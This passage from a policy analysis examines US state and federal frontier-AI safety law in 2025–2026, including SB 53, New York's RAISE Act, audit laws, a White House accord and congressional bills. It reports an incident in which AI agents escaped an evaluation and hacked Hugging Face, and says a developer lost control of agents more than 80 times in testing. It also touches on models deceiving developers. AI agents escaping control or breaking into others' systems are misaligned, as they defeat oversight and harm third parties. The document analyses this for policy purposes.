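The whistleblower rules show the effect of such changes. Employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for raising concerns about catastrophic risk, so they do not depend on the attorney general. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A second article in the San Francisco Public Press reports that this excludes thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers and board members. An engineer on another team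 who notices that a safety test never took place may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Anthropic endorsed the bill days before the final votes, although it would have preferred a federal law. OpenAI did not endorse it. In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with other governments' schemes. It got a small part of what it asked for, since the state's emergency office may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

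The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) described the law as a way to protect the public while helping innovation.

### How large is the penalty?

The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, just at the threshold for a large developer, this is

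$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue.

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. It would have to commit 600 violations in California to face fines as large as the maximum under the EU's AI Act.

SB 1047 would have tied its largest penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, so they would have grown as models became more expensive. The maximum would have been 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million.

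Even a small fine can influence a company that worries about its reputation or an investor lawsuit.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

A gap in the law's incident reporting emerged in its first summer. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

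This is because the definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The same condition applies to stolen weights. A model that deceives its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Wiener's office had listed "loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report, without mentioning that someone had to be hurt.

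Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His view is plausible, because the bill covered incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own or a serious failure of the developer's controls. Still, the bill might not have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that sponsored SB 53, thinks mandatory audits and further duties could have helped companies avoid such losses of control, but a yearly audit might easily have missed a software flaw in one test environment.

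OpenAI then asked for a stricter version of the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Developers would also need stronger protection against models getting around internal controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026) noted the company's change of position in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal addresses the cause of the July attack quite directly, but OpenAI made it only after the attack had damaged its reputation.

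### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. The investors behind Leading the Future campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

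While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in two large states might better withstand federal preemption. Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. They dropped the ban on risky releases and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and continued to ask for a federal law.

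| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new supervisory office |
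| Enforceable from | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's main addition is the supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California's emergency office receives reports but is not a specialist AI regulator. Officials who deal with the same developers every year may notice a vague framework or a suspicious lack of incidents more readily than an attorney general who looks only after something has gone wrong.

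### Outside audits in Illinois and California

Illinois adopted one of the duties that Wiener had given up. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. The annual audits begin in 2028.

An audit can help with the second of the five tests, because an outsider can compare a company's framework with what the company does. How much it helps depends on what the auditor may see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their only alternative was not to investigate, whereas an auditor with a legal right to the records would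 be in a stronger position.

California took a more cautious step in September 2026 with two laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal for state-approved private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 began as a proposal to require AI auditors to register with the state. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills on 8 September, and Newsom signed two of them the next day, creating the first state framework for independent AI auditing.

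The two laws evidently did not require frontier developers to undergo audits. On 18 September, Newsom asked state agencies how California could require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the companies' frameworks, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. He also asked about a "kill switch" for emergencies and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. SB 1047 had included both audit and shutdown requirements.

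California published its recommendations on 18 November. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). None of them binds a company until the legislature passes a bill, and Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

AI Central objects that audits favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. That is a danger if a law covers everyone who builds or adapts a model. It is less of a problem with a threshold like California's, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from the strictest duties.

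### The federal threat to state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul announced her agreement on the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list laws it considered onerous, including any that forced developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Officials could argue that SB 53 does this, since it requires companies to publish documents about risk.

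The order also told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous laws ineligible for certain leftover funds from a broadband programme, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opposed the commission's inquiry (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

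Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law, so the order cannot do so itself. When Trump signed the order, Congress had already left a preemption clause out of the annual defence bill. In November 2025, the California Department of Justice announced in *Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’ Authority* (2025) that 36 attorneys general had opposed the clause.

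A lawsuit against SB 53 would probably argue that the law compels speech or burdens trade between states. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from other states. xAI has tried related arguments against another California law, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. It called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is easier to defend against that charge because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

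A year later, the order had not stopped the states from regulating AI. SB 53 remained in force, Illinois had passed its audit law, and California had added two more laws. The order may still have discouraged legislators in other states, but that would be hard to detect. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to refuse to regulate AI while telling states not to.

### Has any state enforced a frontier safety law?

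The first public accusation under SB 53 came six weeks after it took effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

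California has not announced any action over the accusation. The dispute shows one difficulty with holding companies to their own policies, because a court would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote and could have made clearer. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

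California used much older laws when it took a frontier developer to court over safety. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 and sued it on 16 November, alleging that the company had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

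The older laws let Bonta ask for more than a fine. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe

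80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

The total could be far higher if the court counted violations by how many people the misleading statements reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. In California's case, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

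## What has the US federal government made binding since 2025?

By early December 2026, the US federal government had imposed no general safety duty on frontier developers. Since Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, federal officials have relied on testing agreements, a voluntary review of new models and an accord with six companies, none of which has a known penalty. The binding federal measures on AI deal mostly with exports, government purchasing and intimate images. Members of Congress have proposed several stricter laws, but none has passed.

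### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The oldest of these arrangements dates from 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to the agency's announcement, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, research the models' risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements.

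The agency did not publish the memoranda. Its announcement did not specify how many days the testers would have, whether they would get a version without safeguards, or what a company had to do about their findings, and it mentioned no penalty. Memoranda of this kind normally let either side leave, and no federal law requires a developer to have one, so a company could almost certainly withdraw.

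In November 2024 the US and British institutes reported on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that the US testers tried got around the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic had released the model four weeks before the report, and nothing in the announced terms prevented it from doing so.

The tests can still make products safer when a company wants to act on the results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

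The agreements remained in place under the new president, but the agency's priorities changed. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Because the original memoranda are not public, outsiders can't tell how much this affected what OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to.

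### The June 2026 review order

Trump signed the order on voluntary government review on 2 June 2026. It provides for a month of voluntary access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A shorter review delays developers less but leaves officials less time to find a problem and check that the company has fixed it.

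The duties in the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* fall on federal agencies. The order gives a government committee 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, sets up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, and expands the hiring of AI specialists. The review of "covered frontier models" is voluntary for the companies that make them.

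Trump's order gives officials a way to examine a model, but only if the developer agrees. Biden's order, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, required developers to report their test results but gave officials no right to examine a model, which could teach them more. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, therefore overstates the similarity when it calls Trump's order a "full circle" back to Biden's policy.

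Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should continue to develop through "democratic institutions". Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who soon proposed a compulsory system, also welcomed the policy, though with criticisms.

More than three months later, the government had still not published the framework for the reviews. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates sent Trump a letter asking him to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have good reason to keep some test methods secret, since a list of their questions about bioweapons could help someone build one. But they could publish which models qualify for review and what happens after a bad result without helping an attacker.

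### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump had lunch at the White House with technology executives who disagreed about the dangers of AI. Amodei had called that month for companies to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*. Afterwards, Trump and six of the executives signed a one-page accord, which was unlikely to require much of the companies' leaders because all six had to accept it.

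The six signatories were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended without signing. Both companies train their own models and had signed the White House commitments of July 2023. The accord does include xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments.

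The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative news site, quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
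3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The first layer responds to that summer's hacking incidents more directly than anything in the 2023 commitments, and the other three give it some support. However, the accord does not require the auditor to judge whether a company's controls are good enough. For example, a company's control might be a weekly check of which outside computers its AI agents have contacted. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network on Monday and the company discovers this on Friday, the control has operated as intended. The auditor could therefore approve it, although a daily check or an automatic block would have been much safer.

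The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Keeping this promise may therefore be legally riskier for a company than ignoring it.

### "Morally binding" and the possibility of a law

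The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) described it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", which can only mean that a company should feel ashamed to break its word, since no court can enforce a moral duty. He also called it "almost like a constitution", a comparison Basu (2026) used in the headline of *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, but courts enforce the US Constitution, even against a president.

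The text itself is more modest, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is weaker than the White House's statement in July 2023, which called that year's commitments a first step towards binding obligations. The new text sets no date or condition for codifying the steps, and nobody promises to draft the laws or regulations. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, attended the lunch and then praised the companies' "statement of principles" without committing Congress to legislation.

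When reporters asked Trump why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." He also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. Those agencies can prosecute a person who uses AI to commit a crime. But the main federal hacking law generally requires that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, so it fits poorly when an AI agent breaks into a computer without its developer's instruction.

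That day's legally binding documents were two executive orders, neither of which dealt with safety. In one, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in the other he expanded a government website. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. One of them is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. He has enforcement powers, but they come from consumer-protection law.

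### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no deadlines until administration officials met the six companies again on 3 December. CNA (2026) reports the White House's account, which uses different verbs for different items.

| Layer | What the companies said they would do | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for introducing the controls | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
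| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place for the controls | "committed" | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Meet to review compliance with the accord | "will aim to" | 31 January 2027 |

The difference in wording has no legal effect, since nobody can enforce any of the five items. The order of the dates is a bigger problem. Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they are due to have minimum standards, so an auditor may start work with nothing to audit against. The directors are then due to meet within a month of the auditor's appointment. This leaves very little time to examine a frontier developer, so the first board reviews will probably rely on what the company's own staff tell them. The companies have also set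 no date by which the controls themselves must work.

On some boards, directors described as independent may have little independence. For instance, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can remove a director who causes him trouble.

### Who may audit a frontier developer?

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, made the most detailed criticism of the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safeguards to audit them, and exclude the most serious risks from the review. Customers might still mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole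 system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent checks on the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would probably bring it customers and keep out cheaper competitors. Anyone can confirm her point about the text by reading one page, but her commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy. If only accredited assurance firms could do the work, companies might end up with auditors who can examine paperwork but cannot tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Desai accepts that the work needs technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals.

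Supporters of the accord see it as a start. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to controls and several layers of review. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said the priority was to start the process and find out which self-imposed rules the industry could operate under, perhaps leading to some form of certification.

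The best argument for the accord is its speed. If the companies meet their deadline, all six will have an external auditor a year before the audits required by Illinois begin in 2028. Developers and auditors would learn which records matter and how long the work takes, and legislators could use that experience. This benefit depends on someone outside the companies learning what the auditors found. Under the four layers, the findings go to the board, and neither the government nor the public has a right to see them.

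Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already had internal safety teams, so the second layer may require little new work. External audits and board oversight are more likely to lead to changes, at least at companies that have neither.

### Three federal arrangements under the five tests

| Test | Testing agreements | June 2026 review | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | Outsiders can't tell, because the original memoranda are unpublished | Partly; it asks for about a month's access, but the framework was still secret in September | The December dates are; the standards for controls and audits are not |
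| Can outsiders check? | Government testers see the model | Government reviewers see the model, if the developer agrees | An auditor sees the controls and reports to the company's board |
| Is there a penalty? | None announced | None for a developer that declines | None |
| Who can enforce it? | Probably nobody | The president, but only against agencies | Nobody, unless a company misleads customers and the FTC acts |
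| Who can cancel it? | Probably either side | The president; a developer can simply stay out | Each company, for itself |

Of the three, only the accord provides for an auditor inside a company, who might notice a dangerous internal test that government testers who receive a finished model would miss. This matters because the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted during an evaluation at OpenAI, before any release.

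### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed laws that would do much better on the penalty and enforcement tests. The table summarises four of them. The information on Warner's bill comes from Roll Call, and the information on the Senate draft comes from Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The details of the FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

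| Proposal | Main duties on developers | Strongest government power |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Safety plans; access for officials 45 days before release; incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care | The government could block unsafe models |
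| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Independent audits, continuing safety assessments, incident reports | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model by emergency order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A federal charter; approval before releasing any advanced model | Up to 20 years in prison for violating the ban; loss of the charter |

Warner had introduced his bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). On the day of the accord, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Senators did not vote, so the attempt does not show how many of them opposed the bill. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported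 that Warner intended to keep trying.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Anthropic's draft bill would also have given judges the final say. He wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily, which was reasonable because the bill did not yet have a number and Warner was asking to skip the usual debate. A right of appeal could address his concern about officials' power while keeping access before release.

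Schatz responded on the Senate floor to the case for self-regulation, asking whether companies approaching some of the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Republicans were also divided. Josh Hawley argued in a newspaper article that day for compulsory national security tests before release.

Cruz said he was still working with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

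The Senate negotiators' draft, which Stan described two weeks earlier, takes a different approach from Warner's. It relies on a duty of care, a general legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. This suits a field in which the best tests keep changing, because legislators do not have to list them. But courts usually decide what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt, and a developer may not know in advance what they will accept. The power to block an unsafe model would help with the first of these problems. In return, the draft would override state AI laws.

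### The FRONTIER Act and the proposed ban on superintelligence

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in June 2026. He wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and by mid-November it had eleven co-sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order if a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could stop the company from developing the model, using it internally or releasing it.

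Under Warner's rule on access, officials who receive a model 45 days before its release cannot prevent harm during the months of training and testing before that. The power over internal use could let them step in earlier with an emergency order, provided they knew about the danger and could show that it was imminent. The bill's audits and incident reports might give them the information, though an incident report may arrive only after the damage.

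Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. Her version would override state laws only if they were less strict, expand incident reporting, and add audit and disclosure requirements for companies that use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. If she did, the bill would be stricter but might lose Republican votes it would need in the Senate.

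Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules. Companies would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and premises. A company that lost its charter might have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

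Which models the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Scripps News describes it as a system that exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, or one that could plan to destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secure systems without permission. Some models can already do both. If meeting one criterion were enough, the permanent ban could apply to existing models, although Casar has said nobody would take ChatGPT away. If a model had to meet all the criteria, developers might argue for years that theirs fell short on one.

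Other members have made narrower proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy want to let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers, so that victims could enforce the rule without waiting for an agency.

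### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The new majorities can choose which bills reach a vote, but they can't make law alone. Under current Senate rules, it takes 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump, who promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle" AI, could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, they would need

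290 − 259 = 31 Republicans in the House and 67 − 56 = 11 in the Senate.

Those numbers are high but not absurd, because some Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills. Trump might also sign a compromise that overrode some state laws, since his administration has long wanted to do that. The disagreement over Trahan's rewrite suggests that such a compromise would be hard to reach.

Public opinion gives legislators a reason to act, but it is less clear what voters want them to do. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of those voters may be worried about electricity bills or a nearby data centre and have no view on whether a developer should give officials its model 45 days before release. Voters also passed more than forty ballot measures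 restricting data centres.

The elections will affect investigations sooner than laws. Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon company leaders and demand documents without Trump's signature. But they have not agreed on who will lead the investigations. Semafor reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees. Cruz will lose his chairmanship but can still object to requests for unanimous consent.

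The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. He has proposed federal safety requirements with independent verification, fines and whistleblower protections. A bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members has also formed to help write bills and respond when AI systems malfunction.

### Federal measures that are in force

The clearest example of a new federal law on AI is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can act against those that don't. The law shows that Congress can agree on a specific harm with identifiable victims. It applies to platforms and people who publish the images,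 and does not require developers to test their models.

Companies that sell language models to the government must meet conditions set in their contracts. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that meet his standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If a supplier violates these terms, the agency can end the contract and make the supplier pay to remove the model. These conditions can be enforced in court, but they do not address catastrophic risk, and a company can avoid them by not selling to the government.

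Export controls are much stronger. The Commerce Department used them against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and on 16 November it issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it restricted seven companies in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer that the department had investigated for suspected smuggling. Wilfully breaking the export rules carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years, the same maximum that Sanders and Casar propose for building superintelligence. But the rules govern who may receive a chip or a model, and a developer can obey them without testing its models for danger.

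## Do voluntary promises prepare the way for binding rules or delay them?

Voluntary promises can prepare the way for binding rules or delay them, and much seems to depend on whether governments still threaten to legislate after the promise is made. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut their cars' emissions, and a law replaced the promise eleven years later, after official figures showed that the carmakers would miss their target. Governments have obtained too few promises about AI, too recently, for anyone to tell which effect has been stronger.

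### The argument that promises lead to law

Voluntary promises let companies try several ways of testing models before a legislature writes one into law, after which correcting a bad choice would take another bill. Wang and colleagues add that companies making such promises can pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and can use one approach in countries with different legal systems. Legal risk matters because a company that fears a lawsuit may write down as little as possible about its model's faults.

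Promises can also weaken opposition to a law. Once a company has paid for red-teaming and a safety framework, a law requiring them adds little to its costs and makes less careful rivals spend the money too. Legislators can also use the promises as a starting text, as Wiener did when he codified company practice in SB 53.

Something similar happened in China with the algorithms that recommend news and videos. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan describes how companies made pledges while an industry alliance worked on standards and certificates. He calls this work a rough sketch of the binding rules regulators adopted at the end of 2021.

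A mathematical model of an AI race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) supports a narrower version of the argument. The paper compares two systems. In one, every developer that takes risks faces a penalty, which can lead to over-regulation and leave society worse off. In the other, developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only those that sign and break it face a penalty. The second system gave good results in all the short races the paper considers. But it needs that penalty, and neither the White House commitments nor the 2026 accord has one.

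### The argument that promises delay law

Legislatures can deal with only a few subjects in each session, and they can easily put off a problem that companies say they are handling. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested this idea on voters, activists and government officials in experiments about environmental rules. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

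These results should worry supporters of AI legislation, because activists and officials are usually the ones who push for laws. However, the experiments were about environmental programmes, and people who have read about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers may be harder to reassure.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI laboratories also design their own commitments, define the risks these cover and select the tests. If legislators later copy the commitments, the companies have in effect written the first draft of the law, and anyone who wants to add a missing duty has to win a new political fight. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model, so the paper's claim in April that no institution can do this is no longer true in the EU.

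A promise doesn't cover companies that decline to make it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest, though its ratings are judgements rather than measurements. An industry body can bind its members, but not a company that stays outside or a person who modifies a model with published weights. Voters who hear that "the industry" has agreed to something may not notice that some companies haven't.

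### The theory of pre-emptive self-regulation

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an economic theory of why companies might regulate themselves to avoid a law. People who want a law have to organise, learn about the subject and lobby, and they will do this only if they expect the law to improve enough on what companies already do. Companies can therefore voluntarily make just enough of the improvements that a campaign for the rest is not worth the effort.

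Suppose, for example, that a law would be worth 50 to the public, and that the campaign to pass it would certainly succeed but would cost 20. The public would gain 30. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 35, the law would add only 15, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public therefore gives up the campaign and ends up with 35 instead of 30. The companies also gain if their measures cost them less than the law would have.

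Pre-emption can therefore be good for everyone, but only if companies do what they promise. If their measures are worth only 10 and outsiders cannot tell, the public loses 20 by giving up its campaign. This is a serious risk with AI because outsiders can check few of the promises.

Maxwell and his co-authors also found that companies in the United States reduced their toxic chemical releases when conservation groups had more members, which the researchers took as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. The result fits the theory, but companies may have other reasons to clean up. For example, Lyon writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a sign of inefficient production, in which case reducing it saves money.

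### When does a promise pay?

The company's side of the decision fits into one line. This is a simplified illustration and not the model in the 2000 article. A promise pays for a company when

v < (p − q) × L.

Here v is the cost of keeping the promise, L is what the law would cost the company, p is the chance of the law without the promise, and q is the chance with it. The company's expected cost is p × L without the promise and v + q × L with it.

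If L = 100, p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the expected cost is 50 without the promise and 20 + v with it, so the promise lowers the expected cost when v is less than 30. The table shows how this changes when the promise has a different effect on the law.

| Effect of the promise | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | The promise pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law becomes less likely (q = 0.2) | 50 | 20 + v | 30 |
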